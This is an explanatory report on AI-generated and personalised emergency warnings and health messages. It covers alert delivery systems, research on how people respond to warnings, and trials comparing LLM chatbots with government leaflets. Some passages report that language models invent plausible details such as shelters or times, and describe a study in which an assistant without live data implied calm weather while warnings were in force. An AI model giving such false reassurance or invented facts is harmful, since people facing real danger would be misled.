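# AI-Generated Personalised Emergency Warnings and Public Health Messages: Benefits and Risks

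## What are personalised warnings, and where does AI enter?

A public warning tells people what threatens them and what to do about it. Public health messages are similar but cover slower dangers, such as measles outbreaks, heatwaves or delayed cancer screening. Authorities have mostly written one text for everyone. A personalised message varies with the recipient, so a family beside the river and a family on the hill get different advice about the same flood.

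In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to build an alert system that could adapt its messages "on the basis of geographic location, risks, or personal user preferences", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). Twenty years later, US phone alerts adapt to location, to some extent to language, and to very little else. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write new text in response to a request, can now produce dozens of versions of a warning in the time an official needs to write one. Whether those versions could reach the right people depends first on how warnings are delivered.

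### One flood warning, from gauge to phone

On 28 August 2026, the Charleston office of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, issued a flash flood warning after radar and gauges indicated flash flooding around Highway 301 and Highway 80 in Georgia. The warning (National Weather Service, 2026) lists the affected roads, tells drivers to turn around at flooded ones and gives a number for reporting floods. It ends with sixteen pairs of coordinates that outline the area at risk. The El Paso office issued another flash flood warning the same day at 2:42 pm, set to expire at 4:45 pm.

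AI is already used at this first stage, though mostly for tasks other than writing. Matias and Brandt (2026) report in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that Google's models predict flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead and river floods up to seven days ahead. Google also uses its language model, Gemini, to turn millions of public reports into data for flash flood prediction.

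Somebody then has to decide whether to alert the public. The weather service does this itself for severe weather, but for a chemical release or a wildfire the decision often falls to a county or state emergency office. Any public body with the power to send official warnings is an alerting authority, and more than 1,800 of them use the national system, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*. FEMA gives them no formula for the decision, which its *Alerting Authorities* calls "a matter of local judgment". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 federal audit in which local authorities with access to the system covered 70% of the population. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which takes time.

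The authority sends the alert in a standard machine-readable format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which the nonprofit standards body OASIS maintains. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) specifies that the outer part of each message holds the sender, the time, a status code that separates real alerts from tests and exercises, and a type code for a new alert, an update or a cancellation. The message also contains one or more information blocks. Each has codes for urgency, severity and certainty ("likely", for example, means a probability above about 50%), a description of the hazard, an instruction, and an area, which the sender can draw as a polygon on a map.

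CAP allows simple personalisation. A sender can put several blocks into one message, one for each language or for each group that needs a different instruction, and an optional field names the intended audience. In OASIS's example of an industrial fire that might explode, the incident commander tells everyone within half a mile to leave and people further downwind to stay indoors.

The CAP file goes to FEMA's gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which confirms that the sender is genuine, checks the format and passes the alert to several channels at once. Radio and television stations receive it through the Emergency Alert System, partly over the internet and partly by monitoring and relaying one another's broadcasts. The government's weather radio network and a feed for internet companies also carry it. Phones get it through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the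 US system that broadcasts a short warning to all compatible phones in an area.

Many flood warnings never reach phones that way. The Charleston office of the National Weather Service sends ordinary flash flood warnings only to radio and television. Under *Flash Flood IBW*, the agency's guide to its impact-based warnings, a warning sets off phone alerts only if forecasters rate the damage threat "considerable" or "catastrophic."

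### Why a phone alert cannot address one person

An ordinary text message goes to a phone number, so to warn a town by text, an authority needs a database of numbers and the network has to send the messages one at a time. GSMA's *Mobile Network Public Warning Systems and the Rise of Cell Broadcast* (2013) identifies this one-at-a-time sending as a weakness in an emergency. WEA generally uses cell broadcast, in which each phone mast transmits one message to every compatible handset within its reach, much as a radio station does. Cell broadcast needs no phone numbers or sign-up, and handsets send nothing back.

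That design makes cell broadcast fast and private. According to *Cell Broadcast for Early Warning Systems* (Parsons and Hamilton, 2023), one message can reach millions of phones within seconds without congesting the network, and foreign visitors receive it along with residents. One expert told Parsons and Hamilton, "A broadcast is blind, so we don't know where you are." Cell broadcast also cannot send a message to one person, or only to people over 75 or people on dialysis, because the network does not identify whose phones receive it.

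Senders can still tailor these alerts by place, for example by drawing two areas and writing a text for each. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the phone companies. Under the rules in its *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with looser rules for old networks and for phones that have location services off. Some carriers repeat the alert for people who enter the area later. In 2021, AT&T was repeating alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon repeated them once. Each alert has at most 360 characters, plus a 90-character version for older networks, which the FCC proposed retiring in June 2026. Tailoring alerts further requires a channel with information about the recipient.

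Many local governments buy commercial notification software, which gives them more control over the wording, timing and platforms of a message. The software depends on residents signing up, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many do not.

### Targeting and tailoring

An invented flood in an invented town shows how far the wording can move. The general alert might read:

> National Weather Service: FLASH FLOOD WARNING for Millbrook until 7:45 PM. The Alder River is rising fast and will flood homes and roads. Moving water can sweep away cars. Go to higher ground now. Do not walk or drive through flood water.

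For one district, the town's emergency office could write:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: FLASH FLOOD in Eastbank, from the river to Mill Street, until 7:45 PM. Water will enter ground floors within the hour. Leave now by Hill Road. Bridge Street is under water. Shelter: Northside School.

For wheelchair users in the same district:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: FLASH FLOOD in Eastbank until 7:45 PM. If you use a wheelchair, leave now, before lifts lose power. Hill Road is step-free. Northside School has a ramp at its west door. If you cannot leave without help, call 911 and give your floor number.

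And for one household:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: Ana Ortega, 14 Mill Street, expect flood water at your door by about 6:30 PM. Do not stay in the basement. Take your mother's portable oxygen, drive north on Hill Road and go to Northside School, which has power for medical devices.

The district and wheelchair texts are examples of targeting, which means writing one message for a group. The text for Ana Ortega is an example of tailoring, which means fitting a message to facts about one individual. Both count as personalised messages, and each distinct text is a version. (Warning researchers often use "personalising" for something else, the receiver's own conclusion that "this threat concerns me". The term personal relevance keeps that apart from what the sender does.)

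The more closely a text fits its reader, the more the sender has to know. For the district text, the sender needs a street map and news of which roads are open. The wheelchair text also depends on someone having looked at the ramp. The household text requires a current address, a name and medical information about a relative. Closer tailoring also makes delivery harder. Cell broadcast can carry the district text today, but it could carry the wheelchair text only by showing it to everyone in Eastbank and letting readers decide whether it concerns them. The household text would have to go by text message, phone call, app or some other route that identifies the household.

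### Four uses of AI

Developers train an LLM on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. When asked for a flood alert, the model writes it piece by piece, choosing words that suit the request and resemble similar texts. The result is usually fluent whether or not it is true. If nobody supplies the list of open shelters, the model may name a plausible-sounding school that is not a shelter. A false but plausible statement like this is called a hallucination or, more plainly, an invented detail. Supplying the facts makes invented details rarer but does not rule them out.

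In the most modest use, the model drafts a message and an official corrects, approves and sends it. The need is clear from a sample alert about a train derailment in Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, which announces a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and orders people to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place. FEMA's Message Design Dashboard already offers a more conservative remedy. An official enters the facts, and the tool produces 90- and 360-character drafts, drawing on a database of expert-vetted descriptions and advice for more than 50 hazards.

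Emergency staff are using LLMs to draft messages in late 2026, largely out of sight. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that most experts believe the practice is already pervasive in state and local offices. In October 2026 an Alabama county emergency manager published a meteorologically incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring. Vendors sell drafting tools openly. TelecomTalk's *AlertMedia Launches AI Assistant to Enhance Emergency Communication* describes an assistant that, according to the company, writes notifications in seconds and translates them.

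AI is also used for translation, including by the National Weather Service for some of its forecasts and warnings. An FCC rule in the Federal Register (2025) instead adopts an older method, fixed multilingual templates, for common phone alerts, including those for tornadoes and flash floods. A template cannot contain an invented detail, but it mentions a specific place, such as Bridge Street, only if someone adds it.

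The most ambitious use of AI is to give each person a different version of a message. The software might match each person to a text from a library that people checked and approved before any emergency, or it might write a new text for each person during the event. For emergencies, both forms appear to exist only in studies and prototypes as of late 2026. The phone alert system could not deliver individual versions.

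Chatbots get around that obstacle because they answer questions instead of sending messages, so the resident supplies the personal facts. Public bodies already run them. Quinlan (2026), in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*, reports that some cities are connecting theirs to map data so that residents can ask about places. California's state fire agency also has a public chatbot, although Route Fifty's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) advised readers not to ask it about evacuation orders. Other chatbots are still at the research stage. Lananna's *Can AI be used for crisis communication?* describes Eva Zhao's work at the University of North Carolina on chatbots that help people from different cultural groups prepare for a crisis, and Texas Connect (2025) covers a multilingual emergency messaging bot at the University of Texas.

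A chatbot without live data can do harm by implying that there is no danger. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed real weather service alerts through an assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude. When the assistant could not see the alerts, 26 of its 69 answers implied that conditions were calm while a warning was in force, though none denied outright that there was an alert. When it was given the alerts, no answers did this. But under the same plain instructions, it then raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases with no alert, and this stopped only with more careful instructions. One person labelled all the answers in the alert cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop from 26 to zero is too large for that to matter much.

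### Minutes and weeks

The El Paso flood warning was in force for two hours and three minutes. If an official had asked a model for 200 versions of it and spent thirty seconds checking each one, the checking alone would have taken an hour and forty minutes. CAP allows a sender to cancel a false alert, and systems still delivering it can then stop, but a cancellation doesn't help a driver who has already followed a wrong instruction onto a flooded road.

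A flu vaccination campaign runs for weeks, so staff can check the drafts, test them on a small group, fix a wrong clinic address and write again to people who did not respond. Health services also tend to hold names, phone numbers and records, which cell broadcasts lack, so they can already send tailored messages by text or letter. Researchers can follow the recipients and count who turned up. Such trials are hard to run during a flash flood, which is one reason a good result from a vaccination campaign does not show what would work in an evacuation.

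Some dangers fall in between. A heatwave usually gives a few days' notice, and an outbreak may call for urgent advice in its first days and patient persuasion for months afterwards. Floods can develop slowly or quickly. If forecasters see a river flood a week ahead, there is time to write a version of the warning for every district and send someone to look at the ramp, but if a flash flood is an hour away, there is only time to send text that is already prepared.

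## What makes people act on a warning?

A flood alert can reach every phone in a town, and most residents may still stay at home. People first have to work out what the message means, whether to trust it and whether it applies to them. Disaster researchers have spent more than 70 years studying how people make these judgements, and their findings are relevant to how much personalised wording could help.

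### From hearing to acting

Much of this research builds on a 1990 review by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who described the response to a warning as a sequence. Sutton (2025) diagrams this sequence in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*. A resident first has to receive the alert, which won't happen if her phone is off. She then interprets it, perhaps not as intended, since "flash flood" may suggest a wet road to her and water in the living room to her neighbour. She judges whether it is true and whether it concerns her, then decides what to do. Along the way she looks for confirmation, for example by turning on the television or phoning her brother.

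A failure at any step between receiving a warning and acting on it can keep someone at home. A person may understand and believe every word of a flood alert and still conclude that it is for people nearer the river. Sutton's written testimony to Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (2025), names convincing people that they are at risk as one of the hardest tasks in warning, because experience has taught most of them that they are safe.

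In Lindell and Perry's *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012), people respond to official warnings, to what they see, hear or smell (such as smoke or a funnel cloud) and to what others are doing, such as neighbours packing a car. This information has an effect only if people are exposed to it, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado threatened Saragosa, Texas, warnings on an English-language radio station missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

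People then form beliefs about the threat, about the protective actions open to them, and about the authorities and other organisations involved. With those beliefs they work through five questions:

1. Is there a real threat?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which of those options is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

People who cannot answer one of these questions look for the missing information, then return to the question. If the warning is vague, this cycle can repeat until it is too late to leave. Few people take every step in order, and a highly credible source can sometimes get people to leave at once without any explanation. Most sources lack that authority, so each question a message leaves unanswered tends to delay people's response.

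People who decide to evacuate do not always do so. Lindell and Perry list some who had no car, no safe route or nowhere to go, and families who would not leave until everyone was together. Wording alone cannot remove these obstacles, but a message can include the location of evacuation bus stops.

Lindell and Perry also observe that panic is rare, and that people who respond badly to a disaster more often lack information than the ability to reason about it. Their model mostly describes many people receiving the same information at once and deciding within minutes or hours. They contrast this with models of health behaviour, in which people change over months or years and professionals fit their help to the individual.

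### Milling

When people receive a warning, they look for confirmation, which warning researchers call "milling". According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), this happens whatever the hazard, technology or source. People call relatives, look outside, check the news and watch what their neighbours do, and in the process they come to feel at risk rather than safe.

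In 2018, an official alert wrongly warned people in Hawaii of an incoming missile. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that most of the residents whom researchers later questioned had not sought shelter immediately, but had looked for more information instead. In a real attack, this would have used up some of the few minutes they had to reach shelter.

The National Academies describe causes of delay besides milling. Parents wait for or fetch their children, households with pets hold back until they can take the animals, and people pack, fuel the car and lock up the house. An alert that names a shelter accepting dogs might shorten the delay for dog owners.

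Lindell and Perry note that people who confirm a warning through milling (seeking more information before acting) can become more likely to follow it, though later than they otherwise would have. Warning writers therefore try to include the information people would otherwise look for. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) tested mobile alerts containing different amounts of information and found that longer ones left people less inclined to search and confirm.

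### What most alerts leave out

The information people go looking for is fairly predictable. Mileti and Sorensen identified five contents that a warning needs, and a message with all of them is a complete message:

- the source, meaning who is sending it
- the hazard and what it can do to people
- the location
- the time
- what to do

Researchers at the University at Albany checked how often US phone alerts meet that standard. Olson's *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* covers 6,080 different messages sent between 2012 and April 2022. It excludes alerts from the National Weather Service, missing-person alerts, tests, cancellations, updates and messages in Spanish. About 69% of the messages were the 90-character type and the rest were the 360-character type. The researchers recorded which contents each message included.

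| Content | 90 characters | 360 characters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2% | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Name of the hazard | 70.3% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| What to do | 64.0% | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| Time | 32.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Source | 26.6% | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| Description of the hazard | 16.7% | 33.5% | 21.9% |
| Complete message | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

Only 8.5% of the messages were complete, or roughly 520 in ten years. Sutton described the figure to Congress as a share of the alerts issued in that decade, but because of the exclusions it applies mainly to alerts from state and local authorities, not to tornado or flash flood alerts from the weather service.

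The figure may make those authorities' messages look better than they were, because the researchers counted the time as present if messages gave the time of impact, when to act, the time available or just the hour when they expired. Only 13.6% said when to act. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, had already concluded that giving only an expiry time was confusing and could endanger lives. For example, someone who sees "until 7:45 PM" may not realise that they should leave at 6.

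The review measured what the messages contained, but it does not show how many people delayed because something was missing. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed one type of content at a time from a wildfire alert and a chemical release alert and compared each result with the complete text. How much an omission weakened the alert depended on the hazard and on which content was missing, so counting how many of the five types an alert includes treats some unequal omissions as equal. In an experiment with 579 Sacramento residents, reported in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Walpole and colleagues found that naming the hazard and its signs made alerts easier to understand for civil disturbance, dam failure and wildfire.

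### Ninety characters or 360

The longer alerts in Olson's sample were seven times as likely to be complete as the short ones, though nearly four in five of the longer alerts still left something out. The extra space may not have been the cause of the difference, since the agencies that used it may also have been better trained.

Experiments on message length had similar results, though the best-known ones did not test 360 characters. Bean and colleagues ran eight experiments, seven focus groups and 50 interviews in which people thought aloud as they read. Messages of 1,380 characters worked better than messages of 90 or 140 on understanding, belief, personal relevance and milling. The short messages could not overcome what people already believed about a hazard, so someone who thinks of floods as a nuisance would still think so after reading a 90-character alert.

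Some participants in later focus groups found 1,380 characters too long. START, the University of Maryland consortium that ran both projects, summarises this follow-up work in *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety*. Messages of 280 characters did better than those of 90 or 140 on understanding, belief, personal relevance and stated intention to comply. The 360-character limit is a reasonable choice because it lies between two lengths that did well. However, the National Academies cite research in which stressed recipients read only a few words of an alert and seldom opened a link. If that holds in real emergencies, the first line matters more than the total length.

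Authorities have been slow to adopt longer alerts. Sutton told Congress in December 2025 that many alerts still went out with only 90 characters, six years after the longer format was introduced.

### "Evacuation warning" and "evacuation order"

An alert can contain all five contents and still fail if readers do not know what its terms mean. In wildfire alerts, "evacuation warning" means get ready to leave, and "evacuation order" means leave now. Sutton testified about a study in which a significant portion of respondents could not match the two terms to the two actions. The confusion is understandable, because in everyday English an "evacuation warning" could well mean "go".

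Evacuation terms can differ from one county to the next. Some jurisdictions use levels 1, 2 and 3, others use Ready, Set and Go, and others use voluntary and mandatory evacuation. Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues (2023), in *Ember Alerts*, coded 1,284 wildfire alerts sent between January 2020 and April 2022 and found inconsistent evacuation terms both between and within states. Acronyms were common in both short and long messages.

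People can misunderstand even ordinary phrases in a warning. After a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado, Bean and colleagues surveyed residents by telephone. Respondents differed widely on what "proceed to higher ground" meant. More than a quarter of the people who had received a phone alert did not think it was meant for them, which the researchers partly blame on the phrase "in this area". Naming a street would have made this clear to many of them, and the same message could have gone to every phone.

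### Building a message from checked parts

An official managing a chemical leak at 3 am also has to remember all this. In *The Warning Lexicon*, Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023) aimed to help officials by writing most of a warning in advance. They extracted 372 statements telling people what to do from 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas. After they merged duplicates and dropped unsuitable events, 112 protective actions remained. They also wrote 93 statements describing what 48 hazards, from tornadoes to telephone outages, can do.

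Fifteen hazard specialists checked the content, and five experts in communication and public health then reviewed the language. The team deleted "stay away from sick people" after one of the five objected that it could stigmatise some groups and that nobody can reliably tell who is sick on a crowded street.

To write an alert, the official names the sender, picks the hazard, takes the matching impact statement, chooses from the list of protective actions and adds the place, the time and where to get updates. The recommended order for a 360-character alert is source, hazard, location, what to do and time. Capitals mark the words people should see first, such as LEAVE NOW. FEMA's Message Design Dashboard uses these parts and also covers missing-person alerts and all-clear messages. Sutton's team trained more than 500 emergency managers to use it before the contract ended in May 2025.

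One of the texts from the team's later experiments shows what the procedure is meant to prevent. It began, "There is a police incident in your area. Please remain inside, lock your doors". It went on to tell people not to answer a knock, to call 911 about anything suspicious and to wait for an all-clear. The reader learns neither who is writing, nor what has happened, nor where. With invented facts, a complete version might read:

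> NYC Emergency Management: POLICE are searching for an ARMED MAN in Midtown, between 6th and 8th Ave from W 48th to W 54th St. He may shoot at people. If you are in this area, GO INSIDE NOW and lock your doors until police say it is safe. If you are elsewhere, STAY AWAY. Call 911 if you see him. Next update by 6 PM.

The alert fits within 360 characters. Its street boundaries show a reader on West 50th Street that it concerns her, and show someone in Brooklyn that he need only keep away. Both can use the agency's name to check the alert, and the promised update gives them a reason to wait until six before looking for more news.

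### Testing the Lexicon

*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared Lexicon messages with the kind that authorities already send. The study assigned each of 973 New Yorkers to one of five hazards (a blackout, a police incident, an infectious disease, heavy snow or a chemical release) and one of three messages: an incomplete text in the usual style, a complete text in the same style, or a Lexicon message. There were about 65 people for each combination and 324 for each type of message.

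The Lexicon messages scored highest on understanding, belief and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can do what the message asks). They outscored both the complete and the incomplete texts, so the choice and order of words seem to matter beyond including all five contents. Sutton's presentation of the results ranks the three types but does not include the size of the differences between them.

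The same presentation shows no difference on five other measures: personal relevance, the ability to decide, the belief that the advised action would work, and the wish to search for what had happened or for what to do. These include the steps at which milling begins. With 324 people per type, the study would probably have detected a large effect on them. The earlier studies of length found gains in personal relevance, but they compared very short texts with much longer ones.

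A second experiment tested 1,676 people in Detroit, Phoenix, San Diego, St. Louis and Tampa on hazards including flash floods and criminal suspects at large. The Lexicon messages again did better than standard practice in every city, which makes a chance result in New York unlikely. But the people who built the Lexicon also ran both tests, and Sutton, through a private business, advises agencies on alerting. The messages also differed in content as well as style. In the police example, the incomplete message told people to lock their doors, while the Lexicon version told them to avoid the area. The experiment supports using the Lexicon as a whole, but it cannot isolate which parts made the messages more effective.

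The advice in *The Warning Lexicon* applies only to imminent threats with a known location and best response. When the danger is still unclear, *An Experimental Study of Message Strategies for Mobile Alerts and Warnings* (2023) supports another approach. In that experiment with US residents, messages that gave safety instructions did better than notifications without them, and wording that stressed the reader's own choice made people more confident that they could decide well.

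### Perceptions, intentions and behaviour

Nearly all of these experiments show people an imaginary alert and then question them. Some ask what people would do, but the Albany group mostly asks what they understood, believed and felt able to do. Sutton, Olson and Waugh distrust stated intentions because people overestimate how readily they would act when nothing is at stake. An imaginary scenario lacks the cues that prompt people to act, such as smoke or neighbours loading a car, and the obstacles, such as a spouse having taken the only car to work. Asking about understanding avoids the overestimate but is a less direct measure of behaviour, since people may understand an alert perfectly and still stay at home.

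The Boulder survey is valuable because it asked people what they did in a real flood. About a third of residents were already checking local media before the first phone alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it. People who received a message with a link started checking local media and avoiding flooded areas sooner. Fear made no measurable difference to how quickly people did either, so frightening wording is a poor substitute for clear wording. People were reporting from memory, and links were not assigned at random, so the link may not have caused the faster response.

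### What this means for AI

If the review and the experiments are broadly right, state and local authorities can improve most of their alerts without personalising them. Of the 6,080 messages in the review, more than 5,500 lacked at least one basic piece of content. Adding the missing content would help everyone who received the alert, through the existing phone system and without any personal data. A language model or a fill-in template could help with the drafting.

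The case for different versions is strongest for outcomes that the Lexicon messages did not change, such as personal relevance. Bean and colleagues found that a map showing the reader's position relative to the danger zone increased personal relevance, while a map without that position reduced it. The later START work found no benefit from maps in 280-character messages, so it is unsettled whether they help. The Lexicon itself includes a simple form of personalisation in instructions that start with "if", such as what to do if you are driving, or if you are alone and cannot evacuate. Each "if" uses up characters, so a single alert can serve only a few groups this way.

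An AI tool can fill gaps in an alert by inventing details or by prompting officials for them. When an alert omits the time, it is usually because the official left it out or does not yet know it. A model told to produce a complete message may invent a time, and readers will plan around it. Sutton asked Congress to consider requiring alerting software to prompt officials for missing contents. An official who does not know when the water will arrive would then have to find out or write that the time is unknown.

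## Do tailored health messages work better, and does AI improve them?

In the Albany experiments, better-written alerts helped people understand and believe a warning, but did not make them feel more strongly that it concerned them. Tailoring is meant to strengthen that feeling. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from trials of health messages. Researchers ran dozens of these trials before language models could write the messages, and the results are useful for judging the AI trials that followed.

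### Why tailoring should work

A mass-produced leaflet can achieve small changes at modest cost, as Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman argued in *One size does not fit all*, but it cannot address each reader's particular needs and worries. For example, two hypothetical women might both skip a breast cancer scan, Dana because she expects it to hurt and Ruth because she cannot leave work before the clinic closes. A standard leaflet might cover both pain and opening hours, but each woman would have to find the line she needs among 600 words on risk. A tailored letter to Ruth could open with the Saturday clinic and leave out most of the rest.

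Ruth is more likely to keep reading a letter like that because it is plainly about her. She is also more likely to think it over, and psychologists expect opinions formed through careful thought to last longer than those formed at a glance. But careful readers also notice weak arguments. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) point out in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* that the quality of the argument matters most when people read thoughtfully, so the letter should give Ruth a good reason to come.

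Before LLMs, a tailored letter usually came from a questionnaire and a set of rules. Staff wrote paragraphs in advance, and when a recipient ticked a box for "clinic hours", a computer inserted the matching paragraph. Staff controlled every sentence, but they had to write a paragraph for every answer, and the letters could address only problems the staff had foreseen. An LLM removes both limits, but nobody reads its text before it is sent.

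### Thirty to sixty people per thousand

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials with 58,454 participants. On average, the correlation between receiving tailored material and behaving as advised was r = 0.074. This is small on a scale where 0 means tailoring made no difference and 1 means it fully determined behaviour, but the effect looks larger when expressed as a number of people.

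A correlation of 0.074 implies that tailoring leads roughly 30 to 60 more people per 1,000 to act, depending on how many would have acted anyway. This estimate assumes that people's inclination to act follows a bell curve and that each person acts once it passes some threshold. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r converts into a gap between their averages of d = 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. Here d is 0.15. If 500 of every 1,000 people would act after the ordinary leaflet, a shift of that size raises the number to about 559. If only 100 would act, it raises the number to about 129.

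A direct count from breast cancer screening is at the top of that range. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) pooled programmes in which a computer fitted the advice to each participant. It covered 88 studies and 106,243 people, according to the summary in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*. Among women who received tailored material, 56% had regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the comparison groups. That is about one more regularly screened woman for every 17 who received the material. If the effect held up outside the trials, a region inviting 200,000 women would have 12,000 more getting regular scans.

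Krebs and colleagues found that the effects of tailored programmes shrank after the programmes ended, though they held up better when people were reassessed along the way than when they were assessed only once. That makes sense for smoking, where a person in the first week without cigarettes needs different advice from someone who has just relapsed. The effects of web-based programmes lasted a little better. Across 40 studies with 20,180 participants, tailoring gave an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at the end of the programme, and the advantage was about the same in the 21 studies with a later follow-up.

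Some of the studies behind these averages compared tailored material with a generic leaflet, and others compared it with nothing. Noar and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended partly on the comparison group. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* found that tailored messages about exercise outperformed no message, or a message on another subject, in all six studies that made that comparison, but outperformed a generic exercise message in only one of six. Another three studies favoured tailoring, but their results were not statistically significant. This would be expected if the effect is real but small, since a trial needs about 700 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

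Computer programmes against smoking and drinking show the same pattern. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* summarises a meta-analysis of 34 trials and rates that meta-analysis as critically low in quality. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations compared with a placebo and 0.10 compared with another active programme. A health service that already has a good leaflet should therefore expect less from tailoring than the headline averages suggest.

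### Chatbots against leaflets

A chatbot can tailor its answers without a questionnaire, because a parent can type in a worry and get a reply to it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested such conversations in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. The conversations were about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. The 1,297 participants were parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children were old enough for the vaccine but were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status.

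The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group saw no message. Another read their own government's HPV material for at least three minutes. Parents in the other two groups spent three minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and prompted to encourage vaccination. One version used the model's default style, with long answers and bullet points, and the other gave short conversational replies.

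Immediately afterwards, parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with no message, the government material raised the ratings by 0.53 standard deviations, the default chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational chatbot by 0.33. After 45 days, intentions in the chatbot groups were no higher than in the no-message group, but parents who had read the government material kept a modest gain. No group reported more vaccinations than the no-message group.

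"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," senior researcher Sharath Chandra Guntuku told Scheffler in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. Without the leaflet group, the trial's results straight after the conversations would have looked like a success for AI.

An earlier report on the trial, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues' *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), shows how closely the researchers matched the alternatives. The government texts were 589 to 680 words long, and the chatbots wrote 623 words per parent on average. Nearly everyone in the leaflet group reported reading carefully. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes one of the main supposed advantages of tailoring, which is getting people to read at all. Outside a survey, few parents spend three uninterrupted minutes on a government web page. Parents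 spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet, so some of that advantage may exist outside the trial, though it is unclear whether they would have opened the chatbot in the first place.

The trial was also too small to settle whether any of the messages led to vaccinations. In the earlier report, 671 parents completed the 45-day survey, or about 170 per group. With groups of that size, researchers would usually miss a rise in vaccinations from, for example, 5% to 9%. But neither the leaflet nor the chatbots led more parents to take the smaller steps of clicking through to a pharmacy appointment or donating to an immunisation charity.

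A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a similar result. In October 2025, researchers recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and who did not already firmly intend to vaccinate. Some discussed HPV vaccination with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, others read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and others chatted with the model about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the HPV conversation raised intentions to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points out of 100, and the brochure raised them by 8.0. For daughters, the increases were 7.7 and 5.5 points. The model's lead over the brochure was about two points in both cases, which could easily be due to chance.

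In a later analysis, the researchers found that the AI conversations were more likely than the brochure to produce increases of over 30 points. A chatbot might greatly help a minority of parents who have one specific worry and do little for everyone else, which is roughly what the theory of tailoring predicts. Because this analysis was unplanned, the finding needs to be tested in a second trial.

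In an earlier HPV trial that Sehgal and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 Turbo beat a CDC brochure by about four points. Parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure but talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve minutes.

Guntuku's point about fair tests holds for HPV, because governments have spent years refining their material on it. It holds less well elsewhere. A county health department that has to explain an unfamiliar infection at short notice, or in Haitian Creole, may have no good leaflet. For that department, the realistic comparison is with nothing, and a chatbot or drafted message that only matched a good leaflet would be a large improvement.

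### One tailored message or a conversation

Public warnings mostly go one way, so conversations are hard to fit into them. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation is necessary. The participants were 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read a short story unrelated to health, and another read a patient guide from a leading medical journal. A third read a single message that GPT-4.1 had written for them using details such as their age and gender. A fourth talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was given the same details and imitated motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which patients work out their own reasons for change.

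Participants separately rated how likely they were to take a stool test and to have a colonoscopy within a year. Both AI formats raised the stool-test rating by about 13 points, compared with 7.5 for the expert guide. For colonoscopy, a far more invasive procedure, neither AI format did better than the guide. The researchers found no significant difference between the single message and the chatbot, although people spent three minutes longer chatting than reading. A test of whether the two formats were equivalent was inconclusive.

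Still, the result is more useful for warnings than the HPV trials, since a health service can text a single message to thousands of people at once. But the researchers asked only about intentions, immediately after the reading, so nobody knows how many participants took a test. Participants also had to spend at least three minutes on the material, which people do not do with a flash flood alert.

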